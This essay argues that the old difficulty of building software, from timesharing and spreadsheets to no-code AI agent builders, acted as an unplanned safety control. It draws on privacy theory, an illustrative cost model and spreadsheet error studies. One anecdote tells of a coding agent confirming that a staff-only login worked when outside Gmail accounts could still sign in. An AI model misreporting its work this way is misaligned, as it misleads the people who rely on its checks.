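# Incidental Friction as a Safety Control: What Is Lost When AI Agents Become Easy to Build

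## From spreadsheets to agents: who can build software at work

End-user computing is software that people build for their own work, outside the IT department. Spreadsheets are the most common kind, and others include small databases and report programs. The latest kind is the AI agent, which takes actions in other software on someone's behalf, such as drafting an email or filing a support ticket. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (2008), a bank's account of its attempt to control such software, defines end users as business staff without professional IT training. Such staff have been building software for about fifty years, and each new generation of tools has required less skill.

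Today employees can describe an agent in plain English and have a working version the same day. When software was hard to build, organisations built less of it, a second person was usually involved, and the work tended to leave some written record. Nobody planned these effects as safeguards, but they may have worked that way, and if so, something has to replace them.

### The queue, and the ways round it

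Before the 1980s, IT departments ran nearly all of their organisations' serious computing. *Defining and Adopting an End User Computing Policy* (2019), a case study from the British insurer Wesleyan, describes strict controls over design and maintenance and a development cycle so long that the customer's needs sometimes changed before the system arrived.

The department was usually short of people. At IBM Canada in 1974, according to EDP Analyzer's *Supporting End User Programming* (1981), the information systems staff spent 70% of their time maintaining existing programs. For *The Management of End User Computing*, Rockart and Flannery (1981) interviewed about thirty users at a large manufacturer they called "APEX". One programmer there said the central group took eight months or more to start on a request, and that design and coding could then take years. That programmer worked for a rival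 service inside the company and had a reason to exaggerate, but every user they interviewed complained that the central group was slow. Meanwhile, demand kept growing. In *User Managers' Systems Needs*, Alloway and Quillard (1983) surveyed more than 500 managers and called their appetite for new systems "overwhelming".

Users first avoided the queue through timesharing, in which many people used one central computer through terminals and wrote their own programs in languages such as APL. IBM Canada set up an "Information Centre", where four analysts and a manager taught other employees to query the company's databases but did no programming for them. By 1981 it served more than 800 of the company's some 11,000 employees, and these users accounted for a quarter of all computer use. APEX had over 3,000 timesharing users, and their usage was growing by almost 25% a year while the data-processing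 budget grew by 10%.

The Wesleyan case study dates the start of end-user computing to the arrival of Excel in 1985, which is a decade too late. VisiCalc set the pattern for spreadsheets in 1979, with a grid of cells holding data or formulas that, as *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) notes, spreadsheets still have. Spreadsheets moved the work from a central machine to personal computers, where the department that had metered everyone's usage could no longer see what people were building.

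Skill still determined who could build software. Rockart and Flannery estimated, from several companies, that 70% to 80% of end users wrote no programs and used menus that someone else had set up. About 10% built their own applications. Another 5% to 10% belonged to informal groups inside departments such as corporate planning, with job titles like "financial analyst". Several in these groups estimated that they spent over 80% of their time coding. They did not consider themselves programmers, and most felt that documentation was not part of their job.

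Excel and the database program Access allowed more people to build software at work. McGeady and McGouran (2009), in *End User Computing in AIB Capital Markets*, describe bank staff with little or no formal training building increasingly complex applications, often with no standards for testing or changing them. *An Effective End-User Development Approach Through Domain-Specific Mashups for Research Impact Evaluation* (2013) cites a forecast of 55 million people working with spreadsheets, databases and formulas by 2005, and a later estimate of 80 million. The use of formal development methods did not grow as quickly. Cleary, Ball and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating the use of Software Agents to Reduce The Risk*, report a survey of spreadsheet users at a large NHS trust. Only 15% could say that anyone had followed a formal method in building the spreadsheet, and half did not know. About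 70% of the spreadsheets contained macros (small programs inside the sheet). Cleary and colleagues also complain that IT auditors regarded all this as the users' problem.

Low-code tools came next. The builder arranges ready-made blocks on a screen ("when a form arrives, copy it to this folder") and writes little or no code, but still has to work out the logic. In May 2026 Microsoft removed that requirement for workflows in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. People can now describe the automation they want, and the software generates and configures the steps, according to a notice reposted by the IT firm itelio.

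### Setting up an agent in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* (2026) describes an agent that reads a team's calendars and customer documents and writes a brief before each sales meeting. The procedure below follows OpenAI's help page for the product, *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*.

The builder opens the Agents page in ChatGPT, selects Create and types what the agent should do. ChatGPT drafts a plan, which the builder edits before selecting "Build this agent". The builder can then change the model and how much reasoning it does. In the timesharing era, this stage required a specification and a programmer.

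The builder then adds connectors, which are ready-made links to other systems such as Google Calendar, Slack or SharePoint. In the past, a programmer would have written each link and an administrator would have issued the account behind it. Now the builder picks the app from a list and chooses whether the agent will use the account of whoever runs it or one shared connection for everybody. By default, the agent must ask before it changes anything in a connected app, but for some apps the builder can switch that to "Never ask". The builder can also write a restriction in ordinary language, for instance that the agent may email only addresses at one company, and ChatGPT turns it into a rule for the builder to approve.

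After testing the agent on a sample prompt, the builder selects Create. The agent can then run on a schedule, respond to messages in a Slack channel, or start when another program calls it. Only the last still requires some code. Finally, the builder decides who can use the agent: the builder alone, anyone in the organisation with the link, or everyone through the company directory.

In ChatGPT's Enterprise version, agents were off by default at launch, and an administrator still has to switch them on. Administrators also decide which apps are available and which groups of staff may build agents, publish them, or publish them with the builder's own account attached. But these decisions cover groups of people, and an administrator can make them once. OpenAI's instructions don't describe any step where a second person reviews an individual agent before it goes live.

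OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), quotes Ankur Bhatt of the software company Rippling, who says a sales consultant there built and refined an agent "end to end without an engineering team". He says the hard part of building an agent used to be the integrations, memory and user experience, which the product now handles. A customer's praise in a launch announcement is weak evidence of quality, but Bhatt's account of the work that users no longer have to do matches the help page.

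Copilot Studio can be even quicker. In *Copilot Studio Chat*, Pentyala (2026) describes typing one sentence to request an agent to help write blog posts from Microsoft's documentation. The software named the agent, selected the model, set the documentation site as its source and left the agent ready to test. An administrator first had to enable Anthropic's models, which the feature requires. Pentyala also found that the conversation used to build an agent disappears after 22 hours, though the agent remains.

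### How an agent differs from a spreadsheet

A spreadsheet calculates a result, which a person then reads and acts on. An agent can take the action itself. Microsoft's *Add event triggers* gives the example of an agent that detects a new employee in a database, sends a welcome message, creates the onboarding tasks and grants the person access to systems. User-built calculations could also have far-reaching effects in 1981. At APEX, one analyst's undocumented planning model produced regional sales targets that passed through other people's programs into the reports behind salesmen's bonuses. Usually, though, a person somewhere along the chain might have noticed an odd number.

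An agent can also behave differently from one run to the next. A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and a low-code workflow follows the branches its builder drew. A language model's output can vary even when the input is the same, and in an agent that output determines the next step. Classmethod's *[Copilot Studio] I tried making my first agent* notes that, as of 2026, new agents in Copilot Studio work this way by default. One successful test therefore proves less than it would for a spreadsheet. Copilot Studio has a separate function for running many test cases before publication, but the builder has to know why to use it.

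An agent can also run unattended. OpenAI's agents run on OpenAI's servers and can run on a schedule. In Copilot Studio, an event in another system can start an agent. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains that the agent then acts with its author's credentials, and Microsoft warns the author about this before publication. A preview that began in July 2026 allows the agent to use the credentials of the person using it instead, according to another Microsoft notice on itelio's site. Unlike a faulty spreadsheet, which does nothing until someone opens it, a faulty agent with a trigger repeats its mistake every time the trigger fires.

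### How many people build agents

Most figures on who can build software at work come from companies that sell the tools, and the most striking ones measure only how many people use them. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported OpenAI's internal data on Codex, the coding tool that also powers its workspace agents. According to the summary in ClawBeat's *OpenAI is building AI agents for everything. Will everyone use them?* (2026), 98% of OpenAI's employees used Codex, against 17% of organisational subscribers and under 1% of individual ones. It is unclear whether the 17% refers to organisations or to the people in them. Either way, it does not measure how many users built an agent for others to run, or how many of those builders could not program.

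The trade press calls the expected result "agent sprawl". TechRadar's *How to solve agent sprawl*, an opinion piece of August 2026, says that departments are deploying agents separately, with no single owner and much duplicated effort. It gives no figures, and its author is a vice-president at Workato, which sells software for coordinating agents. Rockart and Flannery found much the same duplication at APEX in 1981, so the prediction is plausible, but the size of the problem in 2026 remains a guess. Who can build agents is well documented. Microsoft's *Quickstart* for Copilot Studio tells newcomers that they need no developers, which puts building within reach of the 70% to 80% who only used menus in 1981.

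### Friction and controls

Incidental friction is cost, delay or required skill that limits what people do, though nobody intended it to. The eight-month wait at APEX, for example, came from a shortage of programmers rather than a manager's decision. A designed control is a check that someone added on purpose, with an owner, a record and a way to test it.

A designed control can still work poorly. APEX had a documentation standard for programs written in APL, but it applied only to systems "critical to the business", and users decided which systems those were. Hardly anyone invoked it. APEX's managers had also assumed that each department's budget would deter unjustified computing. They treated the cost of computing as a control without checking that it worked, and departments across the company overspent.

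Controls also differ in when they act. A preventive control stops something before it happens, as when an agent has to ask permission to send an email. A detective control finds the problem afterwards, as Copilot Studio's step-by-step record of an agent's actions can if somebody reads it. The difficulty of building software was almost wholly a preventive control, because it acted before the system existed. Prevention matters more for agents than for spreadsheets, because an auditor may catch a wrong total before anyone relies on it, but an email that an agent has sent has already reached its recipient.

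The hypothesis is that this difficulty acted as a safety control, and that making agents easy to build removes that protection. Some friction may have protected people, some may have done nothing, and some may have caused errors. The hypothesis covers five separate functions, and the early evidence is mixed on all of them.

The first is selection, because a long queue meant that fewer systems existed. But according to EDP Analyzer, the requests that never reached the queue were too specialised, too varied or "too trivial" for data processing to bother with. Requests were therefore filtered by size and usefulness to the department rather than by risk, even though a trivial program can be dangerous.

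A programmer who had to understand a request might also question it, which gave the request an independent check. In Near Space Labs' *The Deploy Button Problem*, the firm's chief operating officer, who is not a programmer, describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a staff-only site for company goals. Claude confirmed that the login worked as intended, and the site went live. The officer then tried a personal Gmail account on a whim and was able to log in. An engineer might have caught this, but engineers make the same mistake, and we can't tell from one case how often a second person helps.

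Friction also limited what a home-made system could reach. At APEX, company data was hard to find and extract, so many users typed it in again. A member of the support staff told Rockart and Flannery that this created a great deal of duplicated data and room for error. The difficulty may have protected the company's files, but it may also have made users' results less accurate.

A project that goes through a department leaves some record, at least a request and a budget line. The systems that APEX's users built for themselves often had no documentation and no one else who understood them. One such system produced short-range forecasts for several parts of the business.

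Delay is the hardest of the five to defend. EDP Analyzer describes a case at the insurer Lincoln National Life, where the data-processing department estimated that a system to track money awaiting payment would take sixteen work-months. While that project went ahead, one of the department's programmers built a complete version in two weeks with a simpler language. The accountants used it for three weeks, asked for changes and got them. When they tried the official system, they didn't like it because it lacked those changes. EDP Analyzer doesn't report which version had fewer errors.

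## How a cost can act as a control

Difficulty or expense can restrain people even if nobody imposed it for that purpose. The theory behind this comes largely from privacy law. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) argues that people owe much of their privacy to the difficulty or expense of intruding on it in the past. When a new technology makes intrusion easy and inexpensive, that protection disappears, even if the law stays the same.

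### Limits that nobody enacted

Surden begins with the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's definition, in which a person has a right when other people have a legal duty not to do something to that person. But people also avoid acts that take too much money or effort, and the person who would have been affected is then about as safe as if a law forbade the act.

Surden calls physical and technical barriers "structural constraints" and divides them by origin. An explicit constraint, such as a fence or encryption, exists because someone wanted to keep others out. A latent constraint is a by-product of the technology of the day. Incidental friction is a latent constraint.

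Surden's main example is paper court records, which were public even when they contained Social Security numbers and financial details. Before courts put their files online, a reader had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and search thousands of pages by hand. A determined person could do this for one case, but nobody could do it routinely for thousands of people. Searchable court websites removed that protection.

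Latent constraints are strong while they last. A prohibitive cost stops nearly everyone beforehand, whereas a law deters people with the threat of a penalty but leaves them able to break it. But the protection depends entirely on the cost, so when the cost collapses, it can go from almost complete to almost nothing.

The US Supreme Court had faced the same problem before Surden wrote. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), it had to decide whether the Freedom of Information Act required the FBI to release a man's rap sheet, a summary of his criminal history. Those who wanted it argued that he had almost no privacy left to protect because the events were already on public record. The court disagreed, citing a "vast difference" between records scattered across the country's courthouses and police stations and a single computerised summary. The government called the protection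 that came from this scattering "practical obscurity". The court also took the money the government had spent compiling and indexing these files as evidence that the information was not freely available without them.

According to the Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under Supreme Court's Reporters Committee*, the ruling lets agencies withhold rap sheets as a category. It deliberately protects people who had previously been protected only because paper files were scattered.

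### The price of following a suspect

Bankston and Soltani (2014) quantified one such constraint in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They started from *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote there that doing this without computers would have taken a large team and several vehicles, an expense that only an unusually important investigation could have justified.

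Bankston and Soltani put an FBI agent's time at about $50 an hour. Following a car covertly takes five cars with an agent in each, and running each car adds $5 an hour, so the total is $275 an hour. With a radio beeper on the suspect's car, two agents in one car can do the job for about $105 an hour. A GPS tracker takes four agent-hours to fit and remove, plus a $40 monthly fee. Over 28 days that comes to $240, or 36 cents an hour. The carrier Sprint charged $30 for a month of a phone's location data, or 4 cents an hour.

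These figures leave out equipment costs and the time spent studying the data, so the real fall in cost was probably smaller. But five cars for 28 days would have cost $184,800, or 770 times as much as the tracker, and no plausible correction for those omissions would close that gap.

Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb for courts that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance at least tenfold. GPS tracking easily meets that threshold, but the beeper does not. They admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary. They expect the objection that the rule punishes the police for being efficient, and answer that efficiency is welcome but a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits. An organisation could use the same rule as a prompt to ask, whenever the cost of doing something falls tenfold, what the old cost was preventing.

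They also predicted that the cost of tracking each person would approach zero as the number of targets grew. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* describes a system close to that point, in which the company Flock Safety scans twenty billion vehicles a month into a searchable national database. Police with such a system no longer have to decide whether a case is important enough to justify following someone.

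### Why nobody has to approve the loss

Surden compares the loss of a latent constraint to the repeal of a law. If a statute had kept court records obscure, legislators would have had to vote to remove it, and everyone would have known what they were losing. When the records become easier to search, that obscurity disappears without a vote. Policymakers also tend to overlook such constraints, because few people ask what keeps an unwanted behaviour rare as long as it stays rare.

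Inside an organisation, too, a designed control normally has an entry in the risk register, which lists known risks and the measures against each, and anyone who wants to drop the control has to ask its owner. A shortage of programmers has no owner, test or entry in the register. An administrator who switches on agents in ChatGPT is deciding whether to adopt a product, and nobody has to approve removing the wait for the IT department.

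A manager can count the hours that a new tool saves, but not the accidents that the old difficulty may have prevented. The hypothesis is also hard to test afterwards, because few organisations know how many bad ideas were dropped while waiting to be built.

People notice the loss of a barrier when it costs them money. Copyright law once relied on the expense of copying, which photocopiers, personal computers and the internet largely removed. Surden describes digital rights management, the software locks on music and films, as an attempt to rebuild that barrier. Publishers and studios had a reason to act because their revenue was at stake. But inside a company, the people a faulty agent might harm are often customers or colleagues who don't know it exists.

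*When Shipping Becomes Too Easy*, an essay on the Mozilla.ai blog, describes the same gap in software teams, where often nobody has the standing to slow the team down. The time it took to write software used to slow teams anyway, but AI has removed this limit, which the essay calls a "natural governor".

Still, a cost with no owner may not have been a control. Surden's framework suggests asking whether people would have made a rule in its place if the cost hadn't existed. A company with unlimited programmers would probably still have restricted which programs could email its customers, but it probably wouldn't have limited the number of programs for booking meeting rooms.

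### An illustrative model

A simple model illustrates what the cost of building an agent can and can't control. None of its numbers come from a real organisation.

Suppose staff have N ideas for software. The value of an idea to its builder follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so many ideas are worth little and a few are worth a lot. Each system costs c to build, and staff build every idea worth more than c. The share of such ideas is exp(-c/m), so staff build N·exp(-c/m) systems.

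Suppose N is 1,000 and m is $2,000. If a system costs $10,000 to build, the share is exp(-5), or about 0.7%. At $100, it is exp(-0.05), or about 95%. Suppose also that 5% of systems have a serious fault, whatever they cost.

Because the values of ideas follow an exponential distribution, those worth more than the building cost exceed it by an average of m, whatever that cost is. Each system built therefore brings its builder an average of $2,000 after the building cost, and the total net value is N·m·exp(-c/m).

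| | Building cost of $10,000 | Building cost of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems built | 7 | 951 |
| Average value of a system, before building cost | $12,000 | $2,100 |
| Expected number with a serious fault | 0.3 | 48 |
| Total value to builders, after building costs | $13,000 | $1.9 million |

In this model, the high cost works as a safety control. The organisation usually has no seriously faulty systems while the cost is high, but has dozens after it falls. However, the high cost also blocks 993 ideas, which account for about 96% of the total value of all the ideas.

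Whether the change is good overall depends on how much a fault harms people other than the builder. With a 5% chance of a fault, a harm of $40,000 per faulty system averages $2,000 per system built, which exactly cancels the builder's average gain. Cheap building is better for everyone taken together if the typical harm is below $40,000, but each additional system makes matters worse on average if it is above. At $100,000 per fault, the overall loss is about $20,000 with the high building cost and $2.9 million with the low one. The break-even figure depends on the assumed distribution, but every organisation has one, though hardly any could say what it is.

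### Selecting by value instead of danger

The weakness of cost as a control is that it selects ideas by their value to the builder, regardless of their danger to others. In the model, the high cost reduces the number of faulty systems only by reducing the total number built, and 5% of those built are still faulty.

Real organisations may do worse than the model, because more valuable agents can also be more dangerous. An agent that grants new employees access to company systems is worth more than one that tidies a mailing list, but it can also do more damage. A high building cost stops the mailing-list agent and allows the access agent. The cost of following a suspect similarly limited surveillance to the cases that mattered most to the police, which were not necessarily those where it did the least harm.

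Surden makes the same point in legal terms. Latent constraints, like laws, stop some harmless conduct (they are over-inclusive) and miss some harmful conduct (they are under-inclusive). Surden therefore recommends "least constraint", which means preventing only the behaviour known to be undesirable, rather than rebuilding a lost constraint exactly as it was. Surden suggests asking which cost a technology lowers, which unwanted behaviour that cost was holding back, and what else could restrain that behaviour without restricting the technology's useful applications.

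The model gives a rough estimate of the value of such targeting. Suppose building costs $100 and every system also goes through a $500 review that finds and fixes 80% of faults. People would then build 741 systems, of which about seven would be seriously faulty, and the total net value would be about $1.5 million. To reduce the number of faulty systems to seven through cost alone, the organisation would have to raise the building cost to about $3,800, which would leave 148 systems and a net value of about $300,000. The 80% figure is optimistic, since nothing guarantees that a real reviewer would catch that many faults. Even with this review, there would be far more faulty systems than there were at the original $10,000 cost.

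Friction can also be designed to fall mainly on harmful behaviour. Ohm and Frankle's *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018) collects examples of systems that engineers deliberately made slower or more laborious than necessary. One is a proposal by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor to require a small amount of computation from the sender of every email. Ordinary users would barely notice, but a spammer sending millions of messages would need a prohibitive amount of computing power. The computation required grows with the number of emails sent, whereas building software took about the same effort whether the program was safe or dangerous.

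The iPhone's passcode lock works similarly. In the version Ohm and Frankle describe, the first four wrong guesses bring no delay, the fifth brings a one-minute wait, and by the ninth the wait is an hour. These delays take little time from a forgetful owner but keep a thief from trying every combination. Some owners who badly forget their code still face long waits, and some thieves who guess well still get in. But Apple can change the delays if they prove too harsh or too lenient, whereas nobody could adjust a shortage of programmers that precisely.

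Ohm and Frankle present their work as a continuation of Surden's, because a deliberate inefficiency can replace a latent constraint that technology has removed. They use "inefficiency" as a computer scientist would, and concede that an economist might call these designs efficient solutions to a broader problem.

The people who impose designed friction can also waive it, a weakness that incidental friction lacked. The stock exchange IEX delays every order by 350 microseconds so that high-speed traders can't exploit their head start. Software would have done this more cheaply, but IEX sends the orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. This makes the delay harder to waive, because customers can inspect the cable and the exchange can't quietly shorten it by changing code.

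### Whether effort forced people to think

In 2026, several software developers argued that the effort of writing code had improved their judgment. This claim differs from Surden's. Effort might filter out bad ideas, but it might also make people think harder about the ideas they keep.

The designer and engineer Emil Kowalski makes the first point in nearly the same terms as the model. He argues that when code was expensive, only the stronger ideas lasted long enough to be built. Now that an idea can become an app in minutes, he sees many apps with little thought behind them. The table may explain why. When the cost of building falls from $10,000 to $100, the average value of a system falls from $12,000 to $2,100. Someone browsing new software would see quality decline even as total value rose more than a hundredfold.

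Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, makes the second point in a July essay, *The Tower Keeps Rising*, quoted in Willison (2026). Before AI agents existed, he writes, changing another team's data storage meant reading that team's code, asking questions and perhaps negotiating with a third team. He says much of that was waste, but some of it showed people whether they still agreed about how the system worked.

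In the conference talk *The Friction Is Your Judgment* (Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro, 2026), Ronacher says, "Without friction, there is no steering." The speakers add that a programmer who writes careless code tends to feel bad about it, while an agent has no such discomfort to pass on. Their example is a program that can't find its settings file and silently loads default values, so nobody notices until it has written wrong data for two hours. They also report that marketing staff and chief executives now contribute code, while the engineers remain responsible for it.

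Some of Ronacher's examples show only that deliberate friction can be useful. *Some Things Just Take Time* (Ronacher, 2026) defends compliance procedures and cooling-off periods, and the talk praises service-level objectives, which are targets for how reliable a system must be. People created all of these on purpose, so they are not evidence that accidental friction was useful. The storage example is better evidence, because nobody designed those conversations as a check.

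The opposing view is that valuing this friction is nostalgia for waste. *Code has always been the easy part* (2026) sympathises with programmers who feel a loss, but welcomes the fall in the cost of code and maintains that writing it was never the hard part. If that is right, the cost of writing code can't have been the source of much of the judgment. *Code is cheap*, an essay from the makers of the web library htmx, partly agrees, but replies that coding was at least part of the problem.

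Making systems easier to build can also improve judgment. Kowalski, who defends friction, concedes that building two versions and comparing them is often better than theorising about which would work. At the insurer Lincoln National Life, the accountants learned what they needed by using the two-week version of their payment system, not through the longer official project.

None of these developers measured anything, and most of them write about professionals, who already know what a careful programmer would worry about. A sales manager building a first agent may not think of those problems, however long the work takes. Vivek Patel suggests separating the thinking from the delay. Days of friction used to expose contradictions and shaky assumptions in a plan. Patel argues that AI tools could now expose them, but that developers mostly use the tools to write code.

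## How often people make errors in spreadsheets, and why they miss them

Spreadsheets show what happened the last time building software became easy. Researchers have been counting the mistakes in them since the 1980s. Some gave volunteers small spreadsheet problems and recorded how many they got wrong. Others audited spreadsheets that organisations were using.

### Errors in the laboratory

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Raymond Panko, 2000) collected experiments in which 998 people built 1,170 spreadsheets from written problems. Each problem had a known answer, so the experimenters could identify every error. Most of the spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells, yet 51% contained at least one mistake.

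Several of the experiments used the "wall task", in which people calculate the price of a garden wall from its size, the cost of the materials, the crew's wages and a profit margin. The task needs no specialist knowledge, but 35% of one group of 102 undergraduates got it wrong. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that 53% of the errors in one wall-task experiment were omissions. The instructions described crews of two working three eight-hour days, and people forgot to multiply by the number of workers, days or hours. Another 44% were errors of logic, and only 3% were slips such as pointing to the wrong cell.

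The 2016 paper also gives an average cell error rate of 3.9%, from 14 experiments with 967 people. This rate counts only cells where a mistake was made, not cells that are wrong because they use a wrong number from elsewhere. It is compatible with the 51% figure, which is a share of spreadsheets rather than cells. The numbers of people differ because the 998 include 223 who worked in pairs or larger groups, while all 967 worked alone. Some of the 967 must also have taken part in experiments missing from the earlier review.

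### Errors in working spreadsheets

In Panko's papers, the share of spreadsheets in use at real organisations that had errors ranges from 24% to 94%, depending on which audits are included. In 2000 Panko counted 367 spreadsheets, of which 24% had errors. (The audits listed add up to only 347, but this doesn't change the percentage.) About three-quarters of the spreadsheets came from a 1992 check of British small businesses, in which tax inspectors recorded only errors large enough to increase the tax due. Excluding audits from before 1997 leaves 54 spreadsheets, of which 91% had errors. In 2016 Panko put back one older audit and added 30 financial models from a consultancy that had found problems in every one. Of the resulting 85 spreadsheets, 94% had errors.

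Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, doubt that anyone can calculate a reliable average from such audits. Most of the auditors said little about what they counted as an error or how they searched. Panko once put the average cell error rate in the field at 5.2%, but that figure depended heavily on the same 30 financial models. The consultancy's rate for those models was 6.9%, which included every first-draft formula that an auditor had raised an "issue" about. The builders then revised each model an average of six times before completing it.

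Powell and colleagues are also wary of applying laboratory results to the workplace. In an experiment, one person builds a small spreadsheet in a short session and rarely uses it afterwards. Workplace spreadsheets are usually larger, and a team may build them over a long period. Repeated use also gives people a chance to notice mistakes.

*An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008) reports an audit of 50 completed spreadsheets from a range of organisations. The auditors were students and recent graduates who knew Excel well and had about ten hours of training. They first ran two checking programs. One maps each sheet to show which formulas are copies of others, so any cell that breaks the pattern stands out. The auditors then read the formulas they had not yet checked.

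There were errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets. Of the 270,722 formulas, 4,855 (1.79%) were wrong. These came from only 483 separate mistakes, because copying a faulty formula also copies its error.

The true rate could be lower or higher. In 2,111 of the faulty cells, someone had typed a fixed number into a formula, which may be correct today but won't update when circumstances change. Most other researchers treat this as bad practice rather than an error, and Panko puts the rate without these cells at 0.9%. But the auditors spent an average of just 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and could not question its builder. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) argues that they may have missed many errors that checking programs can't find. Audits that took about a week per spreadsheet found cell error rates of 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%. A range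 of 1% to 2.5% therefore seems reasonable for finished spreadsheets, somewhat below the laboratory average.

### What the errors were worth

A wrong formula matters only if it changes a number that somebody uses. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, collected one spreadsheet from each of 25 builders at five organisations. Two researchers separately audited each spreadsheet, then pooled their findings and discussed every suspicious item with the builder.

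They raised 381 issues, but only 117 turned out to be errors. If the same proportion held for the consultancy's financial models, the 6.9% would fall to about 2%, in line with the other audits.

The researchers then corrected each error and recorded how much the most important affected cell changed. In 47 cases nothing changed, often because the wrong cell and the right one happened to contain the same value. Of the 66 errors whose effect they could express as a percentage, 47 changed the result by less than 10%, but four changed it by more than 100%. The largest change was about $110 million, though a company loses money only when someone acts on the wrong number.

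The quality of a spreadsheet seemed to have little to do with what was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets was a schedule for doctors and nurses at a medical practice, where a mistake would at worst have given someone an awkward shift. Yet a large financial firm calculated tax liabilities in the billions with spreadsheets that the researchers found error-prone and hard to understand. This was an impression, not a measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that people build spreadsheets more carefully when the risk is greater.

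One small consulting company submitted five spreadsheets without any errors. Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, argues that this can't have been luck. Only four of the other 20 spreadsheets were free of errors, and at that rate the chance of five in a row is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. Croll singled out the firm after seeing the results, which makes luck look less likely than it was, and the volunteers chose which spreadsheets to submit. Even so, the result suggests that some organisations can build reliable spreadsheets. Croll believes the firm must have tested its spreadsheets rigorously, but did not observe it doing so.

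### How small error rates add up

An error rate of 1% sounds low, but a large spreadsheet offers many chances to make a mistake. Suppose each formula has a probability p of containing an error. The chance that one formula is right is 1 - p, and the chance that all n formulas are right is (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

1 - (1 - p)^n

If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 formulas in a spreadsheet are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 63%.

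| Error rate per formula | 10 formulas | 100 formulas | 1,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 3.9% | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |

*Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives a similar table and counts a formula and its copies as one. In the audit of 50 spreadsheets, the median spreadsheet had 1,294 formulas, but only 105 or 193 distinct ones, depending on which program counted them. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one error is 65% with 105 formulas and 86% with 193.

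The calculation assumes that every formula is equally likely to be wrong and that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Real errors cluster. Someone who misunderstands depreciation will probably get it wrong throughout, while a careful builder may make no mistakes. The 25 spreadsheets in the study of financial effects had an average of 4.7 errors each. If those errors had been scattered at random, only about 1% of spreadsheets would have had none, so probably all 25 would have contained at least one, but nine had none. So for a given average error rate, the calculation tends to overstate how many spreadsheets contain an error.

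It also counts errors that don't change a result. In the same study, about 60% of errors changed one. If that holds generally, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has about a 45% chance of containing an error that changes a result, instead of 63%. That is still far too high for a spreadsheet that nobody checks.

### Programmers make mistakes at a similar rate

If professional programmers simply made fewer mistakes, the skill that programming once required would have been a direct protection against errors. The evidence points elsewhere. Panko compares the 3.9% for spreadsheet cells with four large collections of inspections in the software industry:

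- 1.9% of lines of code contained an error in more than 6,000 industrial inspections.
- The National Software Quality Experiment found a rate of 2.0%.
- At Cisco, 2,500 inspections found a rate of 3.2%.
- At AT&T, the rate was 3.7% across 2.5 million lines.

A line of code differs from a spreadsheet cell, and most of the people in the spreadsheet experiments were students. But the comparison may understate the programmers' error rates, because their figures include only the errors that inspectors found. Panko notes that team inspections usually find 60% to 80% of errors, which would put the programmers' true rates between 2.4% and 6.2%.

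Experience with spreadsheets seems to help, but it is unclear how much. On the wall task, the cell error rate was 2.2% for undergraduates, 2.1% for MBA students with little experience, and 1.1% for MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience. Panko reports no statistically significant difference between the groups, but the experienced group had only 17 people, too few to rule out a real improvement. Even if experience halves the error rate, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas would still probably contain a mistake.

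The larger difference between programmers and spreadsheet builders comes after the first draft. Software companies remove roughly 90% of the errors in a program before they deliver it, mainly by running it on test cases and having teams read the code line by line. In a survey of 84 software projects, testing took 27% to 34% of development resources, and according to a later report, it took 40% to 60% of working time for Microsoft's teams. Even then, about 0.1% to 0.3% of lines contain errors. Spreadsheet builders rarely do anything comparable. When someone does inspect a spreadsheet, they usually work quickly and alone, and a lone reviewer misses many of the errors.

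In the table above, reducing the error rate per formula from 3.9% to 0.1% lowers the chance of at least one error in 100 formulas from 98% to 10%. No plausible difference in skill between programmers and other people would have so large an effect.

So the need for programming skill probably protected organisations chiefly because it sent work to programmers, who tested it. Spreadsheets removed that need. The users who took over the work were about as accurate as the programmers, but they had no habit of testing and nobody required them to test.

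Panko's figures on testing call for caution because they come largely from commercial software companies, and an overworked internal IT department may have tested much less. Testing is also better at finding code that doesn't do what the programmer intended than at finding a programmer's misunderstanding of the business. An accountant who builds a payment system may have fewer such misunderstandings. Settling the question would take a study in which programmers and users built the same system.

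### Why builders miss their own errors

People who build spreadsheets rarely see a need to test them, because they believe they have made few mistakes. In a 1999 experiment that Panko describes, participants built a spreadsheet and then estimated how likely it was to contain an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of them had made one. When the experimenters told them this and asked who thought they were in the successful 14%, well over half raised their hands.

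These were students, but professionals can be overconfident too. In a 1987 experiment, nine experienced builders made 27 spreadsheets and were highly confident in them, but 63% contained errors. Panko also reports that developers who claimed to spend a lot of time on testing typically said it would be crazy to spend 20% to 40% of their time on it.

Panko's explanation for this overconfidence is that people remember the mistakes they correct but do not know how many they missed. Each correction therefore makes them feel more careful, although it may be a sign that more errors remain.

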